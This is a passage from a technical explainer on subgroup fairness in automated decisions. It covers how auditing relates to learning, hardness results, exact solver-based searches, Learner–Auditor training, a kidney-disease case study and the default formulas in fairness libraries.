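With only a few protected attributes, an auditor can compute the weighted gap (prevalence times one-versus-all gap) of every subgroup and take the largest. An attribute with v values offers v + 1 choices, because a subgroup's definition either uses one of the values or leaves the attribute out. The number of subgroups is the product of these choices minus one, because leaving out every attribute gives the whole population. For New York's categories of sex and of race and ethnicity, that is 3 × 8 − 1 = 23. Adding five age bands gives 143, and adding disability (yes or no) gives 431.

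A spreadsheet can handle 431 subgroups, but each further yes-or-no attribute triples the number.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Subgroups | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 242 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 59,048 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 40 | 12 billion billion | 385,000 years |

The number of subgroups grows faster when attributes have more values. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) counted 5,772,124,799 subgroups for 14 attributes in US Census data, including age band, race, citizenship and military service. One of their datasets has 13,837 people, so there are more than 400,000 subgroups per person. Each person belongs to at most 2¹⁴ subgroups, so at most 227 million contain anyone and most are empty.

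Subgroups defined by linear thresholds (cutoffs on a points total) are harder to list. With 18 numerical attributes, these thresholds can divide 1,994 records in up to about 10⁴⁴ different ways.

Courts have also worried about the number of possible groups. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024, *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*).

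### What an audit has to deliver

Kearns and colleagues define auditing as a search problem. The auditor sees each person's protected attributes, the true outcome and the tool's decision, but none of the other data that the tool uses. (The auditor may not even know that those data exist. A credit scorer might have bought them.)

The definition uses two thresholds, γ and γ′, where γ′ ≤ γ. If some subgroup in the family has a weighted gap above γ, the auditing algorithm must, with high probability and in reasonable time, return a subgroup whose weighted gap is above γ′. If no subgroup has a weighted gap above γ′, it must return "fair". If the largest weighted gap lies between the two thresholds, either output is acceptable.

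The named subgroup is a *certificate* of unfairness, which anyone with the data can check by counting members and selections. In the hiring example, group A is a certificate for γ = 0.03 because its weighted gap of 0.039 exceeds that threshold. An answer of "fair" is much harder to check because it covers every subgroup in the family.

### Why finding a subgroup amounts to predicting decisions

Give each applicant a score of 1 − r if the tool selected them and −r if it did not, where r is the overall selection rate. A subgroup's signed weighted gap is the sum of its members' scores divided by the number of applicants n:

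$$p_g\,(r_g-r)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in g}(\hat Y_i-r).$$

For group A, that is (300 × 0.565 − 300 × 0.435) / 1,000 = 0.039. To make the sum large, the auditor needs a rule that uses only protected attributes and includes many selected people and few rejected ones. The auditor is therefore trying to predict the tool's decisions from those attributes.

Kearns and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a standard problem called *weak agnostic learning*. The learning task is to find a rule, from a given family, that predicts a label. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the family is assumed to predict the label perfectly. "Weak" means that the algorithm only has to beat a coin flip by some margin whenever a rule in the family beats it by a larger margin. In an audit, the label is the tool's decision and the rules are the subgroups.

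The equivalence is for tools that select half of all people, and it rests on two lemmas. For the first, suppose a subgroup with prevalence p has a selection rate of 0.5 + β, so its weighted gap is γ = pβ. Predict that the tool selects every member and rejects everyone else. The prediction is right for a share 0.5 + β of the members. It is also right for more than half of the others, because their selection rate must be below 0.5. Overall, it is right more than 0.5 + γ of the time. (If the tool selects the subgroup less often than average, the opposite prediction works.)

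The second lemma goes in the opposite direction, from a predictive rule to a certificate. Suppose a rule predicts decisions correctly 0.5 + γ of the time. Its advantage over a coin flip is the sum of two parts, one from the people it marks as selected and one from the people it marks as rejected, so at least one part must be γ/2 or more. Each part equals the weighted gap of that set of people, so one of the two sets is a certificate at γ/2.

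Hsu and colleagues give an exact formula for any selection rate. With G = 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for others,

$$P(\hat Y=G)=r\,p_g+(1-r)(1-p_g)+2\,p_g\,(r_g-r).$$

The first two terms are the agreement expected if membership and selection were unrelated. When r is one half, they sum to one half for any subgroup size, so the most accurate rule also has the largest weighted gap.

At other selection rates, accuracy can be misleading. In the hiring example, predicting selection for A and rejection for everyone else is right for 565 applicants: 300 selected members of A and 265 rejected applicants outside it. The expected agreement is 487, and the surplus of 78 is twice A's weighted gap. But predicting rejection for all 1,000 applicants is also right 565 times, so an auditor who looked only for the most accurate prediction would have no reason to notice A. Adding up the scores avoids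 this problem because a rule that includes everybody or nobody gets a total of zero.

### Why no fast method works on all data

Because of this equivalence, known difficulties in learning also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues use it to prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are datasets that no polynomial-time algorithm can audit (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). This holds whether the subgroups are conjunctions, such as "women over 60", or linear thresholds.

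One of the results they rely on, by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, is that finding a linear threshold that matches 51% of the labels is NP-hard, even when some conjunction matches 99%. No polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. For a tool that selects half of all people, a 99% match corresponds to a weighted gap of 0.245, and a 51% match to a gap of 0.005. A subgroup could therefore have nearly the largest weighted gap possible, and a fast search might still not find one with a gap of 0.005.

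These are worst cases, and a company's applicants may not resemble them. The equivalence also holds separately for each dataset, so if an ordinary learning method predicts a tool's decisions well from protected attributes, it has found an unfair subgroup, even if it would predict poorly on other data. Kearns and colleagues therefore search with linear regression.

### Searching with a regression

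An auditor can run the search in six steps:

1. Split the records at random into a search half and a confirmation half. To audit false positive rates, keep only the people who did not deserve selection.
2. In the search half, subtract the overall rate from each decision, coded as 1 or 0.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the result from the protected attributes.
4. Put everyone with a positive prediction into the subgroup. The remaining people are its complement and have the same weighted gap, so one regression covers both favored and disfavored subgroups.
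5. Compute the subgroup's prevalence times its gap. For false positives, divide the number of members by everyone in that half of the records, including the people left out in step 1.
6. Apply the same rule, unchanged, to the confirmation half, and compare the new weighted gap with γ.

The last step matters because a search always finds a subgroup with some gap. Suppose a tool selects half of 2,000 applicants without regard to 18 protected attributes. If the auditor searches all 2,000 records, the regression will typically find a subgroup with a weighted gap of about 0.02, entirely by chance. In new data, that subgroup's expected signed gap is zero. The auditor also tests only one subgroup on the new data, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

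The search can find nothing even when a disparity exists. The regression misses even the original gerrymandering example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women. Neither race nor sex predicts acceptance by itself, so both slopes are zero and the regression predicts the same result for everybody. Yet "black men" is a linear threshold subgroup with a weighted gap of 0.125. Adding a column for the product of race and sex would fix this case, but 18 attributes would need 153 such columns to cover every pair, and a disparity could still depend on three attributes at once.

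*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that too little data can also hide a disparity in a small subgroup, even when the search covers every subgroup.

### The audit of a model that passed on single attributes

Kearns and colleagues tried the regression search on a model that had already passed a simpler audit. The model predicts which of 1,994 US communities have high rates of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes are numbers such as the percentage of residents in each racial group, each group's average income and the racial makeup of the police force. Splitting each attribute at its mean gives 36 single-attribute groups. An existing training algorithm, designed for short lists of groups, brought the disparity in false positive rates among these 36 below 0.03 after 13 rounds.

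The search then covered linear thresholds on all 18 attributes. It found a subgroup with a weight of 0.674 and a false positive rate 0.26 above the base rate, an increase of 61% (from roughly 0.43 overall to 0.69 in the subgroup). Three attributes dominate the rule that defines this subgroup, which roughly consists of communities whose police forces have relatively many Black or Hispanic officers or relatively few Asian officers.

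The definition weights the gap of 0.26 by the share of communities that are both in the subgroup and low-crime. The figure of 0.674 must instead be the subgroup's share of all communities, because if the subgroup contained 67.4% of the low-crime communities, its false positives alone would bring the overall false positive rate to 0.46, above the actual 0.43. Multiplying 0.674 by 0.26 therefore gives a weighted gap that is too high, 0.175. About 30% of communities count as high-crime, so the correct share is between 0.37 and 0.43, and the weighted gap is about 0.10 or 0.11. This is still more than three times the loosest γ in their experiments.

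A false positive rate of 0.43 among the low-crime communities, which make up 70% of the total, would by itself give an error of 0.30, no better than predicting low crime everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model's error as not far above the best achievable, so the size of the disparity is uncertain. Chance is still unlikely to explain the disparity. Kearns and colleagues searched for the subgroup and measured its disparity on the same data, but with this many records and attributes, that would typically add only about 0.02 to the result.

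In their later study of four datasets, Kearns and colleagues also found that models trained to equalize false positive rates on single attributes often failed the subgroup audit. They again tested the models on the same data they had searched, which is a bigger concern for the smallest dataset.

### Data that follow a bell curve

Faster methods might exist for well-behaved data, and Hsu and colleagues looked for them when the protected attributes are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They search subgroups defined by linear thresholds, one subgroup size at a time. Among subgroups of equal size, the expected agreement in their formula is constant, so the threshold that agrees most or least with the tool's decisions has the largest weighted gap. The auditor can skip some sizes with a bounded loss of accuracy. If the auditor moves from size a to size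 b in n equal steps, the best result falls short of the true maximum by at most 2(b − a)/n. Going from 5% to 95% of the population in 90 steps therefore loses at most 0.02, plus any error in the search at each size.

Each step needs a learning algorithm with a guarantee, and Hsu and colleagues had a suitable one only for thresholds through the center of the distribution. Each of these subgroups contains exactly half the population, so the size weight is 0.5 for all of them and does not affect which one is worst. For any fixed precision, the running time is polynomial in the number of attributes.

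This was the first such guarantee for a large family of subgroups, but it is far from practical. The number of records required is the number of attributes raised to a power that grows as the precision ε gets finer. Even if that power were only 1/ε, auditing 18 attributes to a precision of 0.01 would require about 10¹²⁵ records.

Other researchers have developed tests of whether data have the properties the algorithm relies on. If the data pass and the search finds nothing, the auditor can in principle conclude that no subgroup in this family has a large gap. That conclusion would cover only subgroups that make up half the population, so it would not cover a group like D, which has 5% of applicants.

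Hsu and colleagues proved that auditing is hard for linear thresholds of every size, even with Gaussian data. Their proof uses a tool that selects people in narrow alternating stripes along a hidden direction, a secret weighted total of the attributes. A threshold at the edge of a stripe has a small but real gap. To find the direction, the auditor would have to solve *Learning With Errors*, which cryptographers assume is hard.

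Under the same assumption, it is just as hard to decide whether an unfair subgroup exists, even without identifying it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses a similar yes-or-no question. It tests whether a model falls below a performance standard in any subgroup above a minimum prevalence, without having to identify the worst one. This is statistically easier than identifying the worst subgroup, but the hardness result suggests that the computation is still hard in the worst case.

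*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to thresholds through the center. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms whose error shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows. This is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works to a fixed precision.

### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

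Němeček and colleagues gave up on polynomial time and used software that searches all conjunctions exactly. Their measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, compares the makeup of two sets of people. In an audit these are the people the tool selected and the people it rejected:

$$\mathrm{MSD}=\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\big\lvert P(g\mid \hat Y=1)-P(g\mid \hat Y=0)\big\rvert .$$

The two sets could also be a training dataset and a census, to find the subgroup that the training data represent worst. For the hiring example, the discrepancies (calculated before rounding) are as follows.

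| Group | Share of those selected | Share of those rejected | Discrepancy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.690 | 0.531 | 0.159 | 0.039 |
| B | 0.230 | 0.265 | 0.036 | 0.00875 |
| C | 0.069 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.0135 |
| D | 0.011 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.01675 |

The formula has no size weight in it, but small groups still count for less because they make up a small share of both sets. If the tool rejected every member of D, D's discrepancy would rise only to 0.088. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, a follow-up by the same team, proves the exact relation:

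$$\big\lvert P(g\mid \hat Y=1)-P(g\mid \hat Y=0)\big\rvert=\frac{p_g\,\lvert r_g-r\rvert}{r\,(1-r)} .$$

The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst under both measures. In the hiring example the denominator is 0.246, so a γ of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.041.

The new measure does remove most of the effect of a low selection rate. In the earlier example of a tool that selects 1% of applicants and no women, the weighted gap was only 0.005. The discrepancy is 0.505, because women make up none of those selected and just over half of those rejected. A fixed threshold on the discrepancy is therefore more sensible than a fixed γ for very selective tools.

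The size weight keeps the data requirements moderate here too. For d yes-or-no attributes, Němeček and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD exceeds the measured one by no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} ,$$

where N is the size of the smaller set. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, 14 yes-or-no attributes need about 104,000 people in each set. The 14 census attributes need about 430,000, because coding their categories as yes-or-no questions produces 65 columns. Like most such bounds, this one is cautious.

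#### How the exact search works

The search uses mixed-integer optimization, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each condition, such as "female" or "aged 60 to 69", has a variable that is 1 if the subgroup's definition includes that condition and 0 otherwise. Each person also has a variable, which constraints force to 1 if the person meets every included condition, and so belongs to the subgroup, and to 0 otherwise. The solver then looks for the combination of conditions that gives the largest discrepancy.

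The solver avoids listing every subgroup by ruling out many at once. The hiring example shows the principle, although real solvers calculate their limits differently. The set of people inside D with the largest weighted gap would be its 45 rejected applicants, at 45 × 0.435/1,000 = 0.020. A's weighted gap is already 0.039, so no subgroup of D can be the worst, however many attributes the auditor adds. This shortcut depends on weighting by size. Without the weight, a subgroup containing only one selected member of D would have a gap of 0.565, so the solver would have to keep searching inside D.

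Němeček and colleagues tested the search on ten census datasets of roughly 14,000 to 380,000 people, considering only subgroups with at least ten members. Within a ten-minute limit, the solver almost always found the subgroup with the largest discrepancy and proved that no other subgroup had a larger one. The 13 exceptions were on three datasets with many people and many attributes. Two faster rule-learning programs never found a larger discrepancy than the solver did, and their answers were less stable.

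The follow-up compared the solver with GerryFair, the regression search of Kearns and colleagues, on samples of 50,000 Californians from each of five datasets. For linear thresholds, the solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger weighted gaps. It had an advantage, since it sometimes started from GerryFair's answer and had up to 10,000 seconds to improve on it. Even so, the results show that GerryFair missed worse subgroups, so someone relying on it could have judged a tool fair when it was not. On the full datasets, the solver usually came within 2% of its final answer in a few minutes, though on the largest it took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

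Some caution is also warranted when a solver identifies a subgroup as the worst. Hsu and colleagues point out that commercial solvers get part of their speed from rounding and from shortcuts that can make them wrongly return "no solution." An auditor can use counts to check a subgroup the solver returns, but not to check that no worse one exists. For linear thresholds, the solver in the follow-up ran out of time before proving that its answers were the best.

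Conjunctions are also easier to act on. In data on commuting times, the exact search over conjunctions returned "white women", while the linear threshold was a formula with 18 coefficients. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), an open Python toolkit, runs the conjunction search and can also check a subgroup the user names against a tolerance.

The drawback is that ages and incomes must first be grouped into bands, and the choice of bands can change which subgroup comes out worst. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this with a tree-based method that handles continuous attributes directly and separates systematic bias from variance. But a tree that chooses its splits one attribute at a time misses the same kind of subgroup as the regression. In the gerrymandering example, neither race nor sex shows any difference by itself, so the tree never makes a first split.

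## How to train a model against the score

A developer who learns that a tool treats some subgroup badly can train a new model that treats it better. One way is to add a penalty, which puts a price λ on disparity:

$$\text{error}+\lambda\times\text{disparity score}.$$

A model can be trained against the score by adding either a penalty or a constraint. A constraint sets the highest score an acceptable model may have. With a penalty, the way the comparisons are reduced to one score determines which groups' improvement would lower the penalty most.

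### How the reduction directs training

Suppose the company in the hiring example penalises the gaps between A and the other groups, which are 0.10 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.40 for D. The table shows how much the score falls when one group's selection rate rises by 0.01, and when the tool selects one more person from that group.

| Reduction | Rate up by 0.01: B | C | D | One more selection: B | C | D |
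|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Equal-weighted mean | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| Population-weighted mean | 0.0063 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

When the score is the maximum gap, only D's gap affects it at first. After ten more selections from D, its gap equals C's, and the algorithm then has to lower both together or alternate between them.

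The equal-weighted mean gives every group's rate the same weight, while the population-weighted mean gives B's rate five times the weight of D's. But a training algorithm changes decisions about individual people, and because B is five times the size of D, one selection moves D's rate five times as far as B's. Each selection therefore counts equally in the population-weighted mean, whichever group the person belongs to, but selections from the smallest group count most in the equal-weighted mean.

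With either mean, shrinking a group's gap by a given amount improves the score equally whether the gap is large or small. The algorithm can therefore close the gaps that require the smallest loss of accuracy and leave the worst one open. If the gaps are squared, the improvement is greater when the group's gap is larger.

A worst-case criterion can also make predictions worse for the other groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives an example from North Dakota census data, in which age is about ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers. A worst-case criterion on an absolute scale devoted nearly all of the model's capacity to non-white workers and left white workers with predictions worse than the baseline. The paper's alternative gives each group the same share of the improvement possible for that group.

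### Three reductions on kidney patients

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* compares all three reductions on records from American primary care practices. A logistic regression uses measurements and diagnoses from 2017 and 2018 to predict which of 67,397 high-risk patients would develop kidney failure in 2019, and 2,804 did. The penalised groups are Black patients (8,094), Hispanic non-white patients (2,678) and Asian patients (1,427), and the reference group is white patients (53,402). Race and ethnicity are not inputs to the model.

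The base measure is the true positive rate, the share of patients with kidney failure whom the model flagged in advance. Early treatment can delay kidney failure, so missing a patient does more harm than raising a false alarm.

Each group has its own penalty weight, and the penalty works by reweighting patients. Among patients who developed kidney failure, members of the three groups count more in training and white patients count less. If the penalty is large enough, the weights of these white patients become negative, and the model trains as if they had not developed it.

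The program uses the reduction to choose the penalty weights. It draws sets of weights at random, trains a model with each, and scores the models on held-out data. The score combines lost accuracy with the remaining disparity, and α is disparity's share of the score. Three reductions and ten values of α gave 30 scoring rules, but these selected only six different models.

| Reduction (α) | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap: Black | Gap: Hispanic non-white | Gap: Asian |
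|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Population-weighted (0.1–0.2), equal-weighted (0.1) | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Equal-weighted (0.2–0.3) | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Population-weighted (0.3 and up), equal-weighted (0.4 and up) | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Maximum (0.1) | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Maximum (0.2–0.6) | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
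| Maximum (0.7 and up) | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Both means closed the Black and Hispanic gaps and left most of the Asian gap open. Population weights give Asian patients only 12% of the score. Equal weights give them a third, but that mostly led to the same models, because the other two gaps were cheaper to close. The maximum eventually closed the Asian gap, while the Hispanic gap nearly doubled. (Only about 100 of the Asian patients developed kidney failure, so a difference of 0.02 in their gap is two people.)

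The paper reports that the first penalised model cut mean unfairness by 78%, from 0.09 to 0.02, with no appreciable loss of fit. That mean weights groups by population. The largest gap fell by only a fifth, and the mean of the same gaps with equal weights fell by about half, from 0.123 to 0.063.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much performance is lost here, since a model that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate. With the maximum and α at 0.1, the Asian gap fell from 0.24 to 0.17 and accuracy held steady, but the overall true positive rate fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Given the group sizes, the rate for white patients must have dropped from about 0.39 to about 0.31 while the rate for Asian patients did not improve, so the gap narrowed because the model missed more white patients.

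### The Learner and the Auditor

Three groups need three penalty weights, but a rich family of subgroups would need millions. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by adding penalties only for subgroups that a search turns up. They look for the most accurate mixture of classifiers that keeps every subgroup's weighted gap in false positive rates at or below γ, and they treat the problem as a game between two programs. The Learner picks a classifier h and the Auditor picks a subgroup g. The Learner tries to make this quantity small and the Auditor tries to make it large:

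$$\text{error}(h)+C\,\big(\text{weighted gap of } g-\gamma\big).$$

C is the price of a violation, which they set to 10. Each round has three steps:

1. The Auditor takes the mixture of all the classifiers so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. If that gap exceeds γ, the Auditor names the subgroup. Otherwise it charges no penalty.
2. The Learner trains a new classifier to minimise error plus the average of the penalties from all earlier rounds.
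3. The new classifier joins the mixture.

The final model is the whole mixture, with every round's classifier equally likely to make a decision.

The Learner's step is ordinary training with a different cost for each mistake. Suppose the Auditor keeps naming a subgroup that has too many false positives and contains 20% of the people who did not deserve selection. Another false positive inside the subgroup raises its weighted gap by 0.8/n, where n is the number of records, and one outside lowers the gap by 0.2/n. With C = 10, a false positive inside costs 1 + 8 = 9 times as much as an ordinary error. One outside costs 1 − 2 = −1, so the Learner gains by making it. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the effect on people outside the subgroup, apparently because of a misplaced bracket.)

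This makes the Learner overcorrect, which is why the method averages over rounds. Kearns and colleagues later observed this on the crime data, using only two protected attributes so that they could check 400 subgroups directly. The first classifier had more false positives in communities with many white and few Black residents. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the largest weighted gap had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028.

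### Two versions of the game

Kearns and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm, but their polynomial-time proof covers only one. In that version, the Learner adds random noise to the costs before each choice, which keeps the Learner from reacting too sharply to the Auditor's latest move. This method is called Follow the Perturbed Leader. With high probability, the final mixture's error is within ν of the best possible, and its unfairness exceeds γ by at most a constant times ν.

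The proof assumes that both programs can solve their search problems perfectly, but the hardness results for auditing rule this out in the worst case. The proof also needs about 66 billion rounds to guarantee a precision of ν = 0.01 with 95% confidence on the 1,994 communities in the crime data, and each round trains many classifiers.

The experiments therefore use *Fictitious Play*, in which each player makes its best response to the average of the other's past moves. Each player solves one problem per round, with no random noise. This version is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and again only if the searches are perfect. In practice, both players use linear regression.

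In 2018 Kearns and colleagues noted that researchers conjectured fast convergence for Fictitious Play. Samuel Karlin had proposed in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game in which the distance shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though the players almost never face a tie between moves. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one of its games, each player has only 20 moves and a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Both papers use games designed to converge slowly, so the proofs don't show how the fairness game behaves, but developers can no longer assume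 fast convergence and have to check for convergence in each run.

### What subgroup fairness cost on four datasets

On the crime data, most runs had roughly settled after 50,000 to 100,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues varied γ to trace a curve of the best available trade-offs between error and unfairness. At one end, the error is about 0.21 (against 0.30 for predicting low crime everywhere) and the Auditor finds no unfairness. At the other, the error is 0.12 and the worst weighted gap is 0.025.

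Early reductions in the weighted gap add less error for their size than later ones. In the follow-up study, reducing the gap from 0.026 to under 0.005 raised the error from 0.12 to 0.16, and removing the rest raised it by about another 0.04.

The follow-up by Kearns and colleagues compares two kinds of training on four datasets. One protects every subgroup that a linear threshold can define, and the other protects only groups defined by a single attribute.

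| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Convergence | Subgroup fairness after single-attribute training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Good | Much worse than with subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Good, within thousands of rounds | Nearly as good |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Still unsettled after about 180,000 rounds | Much worse |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Poor | Worse, with no clear pattern |

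(The Law School and Adult figures are for subsamples with roughly equal numbers of each outcome.)

The increase in error from subgroup fairness varied widely between datasets. Across the whole trade-off curve, the error changed by nearly ten percentage points on the crime data but by less than two on the Student data. On the Student data, subgroup training brought the worst weighted gap to zero and added about two points of error. Single-attribute training added over three points and got the gap no lower than 0.002.

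Single-attribute training did about as well as subgroup training on the Law School data, which have few protected attributes, but much worse on Adult, which has even fewer. Having few protected attributes therefore doesn't ensure that single-attribute training will work as well. In a few cases, single-attribute training produced a model that was slightly better on both error and subgroup fairness than those from subgroup training. This couldn't happen if the searches were perfect, which suggests that the regressions sometimes missed the best answer. The Auditor's regression can also miss the worst subgroup, so the true unfairness may be higher than the curves show.

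### Exact limits on every subgroup

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* replaces both regressions with a solver and trains one classifier instead of a mixture. The solver minimises the average of the error rates for the two outcomes while keeping every subgroup's weighted gap in false positive rates at or below a limit γ.

One of its census datasets has 56 million subgroups, too many to write a constraint for each, so the solver starts with no subgroup constraints. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a subgroup that violates the limit and adds a constraint for that subgroup. No run needed more than 47 constraints, because fixing the worst few subgroups usually brings the others under the limit too.

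The tests used 20,000 Californians from each of five datasets, half for training and half for testing, with a four-hour time limit. The fairness limit γ was 0.01 on four of the datasets. It was 0.005 on the fifth, where the unconstrained model already met the 0.01 limit. On the training data, the solver met the fairness limit almost exactly, with a modest and sometimes negligible loss of accuracy. On the test data, the worst weighted gap was mostly below 1.5 times γ.

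GerryFair, the software version of the Learner–Auditor game, was generally less reliable. On the public health coverage data, it had lower accuracy and broke the limit even on its training data. But it ran for at most 2,880 rounds, while the runs on the crime data needed tens of thousands to settle. The comparison therefore shows only which method does better within a few hours.

The guarantee depends on the search for violations, which had only five minutes each time and could miss some.

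The larger obstacle is scale. The method works for linear classifiers and short sets of rules, but with three rules the solver sometimes had trouble finding a model that performed well. Limiting Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy instead of the weighted gap adds variables and constraints for every record, and the solver then often failed to reach a useful answer.

For larger models, the paper suggests keeping the exact subgroup search but training the model with another method, such as gradient descent. Kim and colleagues use an adversarial method in which a second model, the discriminator, measures differences between subgroups while the first model learns to remove them. This method needs only one discriminator, regardless of how many sets of people the developer wants to protect.

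### Randomised decisions

The Learner–Auditor guarantee applies to the mixture, not to each classifier in it. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 30% of men and 10% of women, and another does the reverse. An even mixture of the two wrongly flags 20% of each group, although neither classifier is fair on its own.

A company that draws one classifier at random and keeps it therefore loses the guarantee. If it draws a new one for every applicant, the guarantee holds, but two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, and a rejected applicant might succeed by applying again. Fictitious Play has the same problem because its output is still a mixture, even though its training is deterministic. The kidney-disease and mixed-integer methods each produce a single model.

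### Limits that hold only on the training data

A model can satisfy a limit on the score partly by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Kearns and colleagues tested their models on the same records they used for training. Their smallest dataset has 396 students. At that size, a weighted gap in false positive rates can have a standard error of about 0.009 for a large subgroup, so a gap of zero in training is weak evidence that the gap will be small for the next class of students.

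The mixed-integer tests are more informative because they used new records. With 10,000 new records, the standard error is at most about 0.0025, and the estimate for the worst of many subgroups will often be off by two standard errors. A gap of 0.015 is therefore about what one would expect from a model trained with a limit of 0.01. A developer who needs a gap of at most 0.01 on new data should train with a stricter limit and then check the result on records not used in training.

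The noise threshold in SAFER is another way to keep a model from fitting such accidents.

### Closing a gap from the top

A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Two of the comparison models in the kidney-disease study reduced the gap for Asian patients to 0.12 and 0.10. But they identified only 15% and 13% of the patients who developed kidney failure, compared with 36% for the model without a penalty.

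Some methods make it hard to equalize groups without reducing performance for some of them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines adjusting decision thresholds until groups have equal true and false positive rates. The adjusted model can't perform better for any group than is possible for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so performance for the other groups has to fall to that level. In the paper's experiments, every subgroup lost a similar amount of accuracy.

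Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to show advertisements more equally to different groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the disparity but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

The worse-off group can also gain. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data such as Adult and COMPAS. Depending on the method, selection rates rose by a large amount for disadvantaged groups in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell by a large amount for advantaged groups in 31.3% to 62.5%. So these methods mostly moved benefits from advantaged to disadvantaged groups, whereas earlier studies of images and text found losses for the better-off and no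 gain for anyone.

Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to members of disadvantaged groups. Those groups kept their gains, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average than when they applied the method to everyone. But the tool has to use each person's group in the decision, which discrimination law may forbid.

A developer can also build a floor into the training problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate floor for each group, based on how that group would fare without any fairness requirement. In the hiring example, A's selection rate would have to stay at 0.50 or above, so the company could close the gap with D only by selecting more people from D. That is impossible if the number of interviews is fixed, because each extra interview for D has to be taken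 from another group.

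## How to report a score and check someone else's

Customers, regulators, journalists and others who read a disparity score usually did not choose its formula. Sometimes the developer did not choose it either, because the score came from a software library's defaults. The table shows the scores that five libraries' documented formulas give for the hiring example, where the selection rates are 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D.

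| Library | Default comparison | Default result | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Every pair | Largest gap | 0.40 |
| yardstick | Every pair | Largest gap | 0.40 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Groups the user calls unprivileged with those the user calls privileged | Signed difference | −0.1625 |
| Oracle AutoMLx | Each group with its complement | Equal-weight mean gap | 0.178 |
| FairBench, pairwise report | Every pair | Several reductions side by side | 0.40 and others |

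### What the software computes

By default, Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest. Its `to_overall` setting instead compares each group with the whole population, which lowers the score to 0.335. In R, yardstick's `demographic_parity` also subtracts the lowest rate from the highest by default.

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) makes the user name the privileged and unprivileged groups. In the table, A is the privileged group and the other three are pooled as the unprivileged group, with a combined selection rate of 0.3375. Pooling hides how badly D does, since the result is −0.40 when the user names only D as unprivileged.

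A separate function in AIF360, `one_vs_rest`, compares each group with its complement and returns all the values. It treats each group in turn as the privileged one, so the signs are easy to misread. D is disadvantaged but has a value of +0.353, whereas disadvantaged groups usually have negative values in this library.

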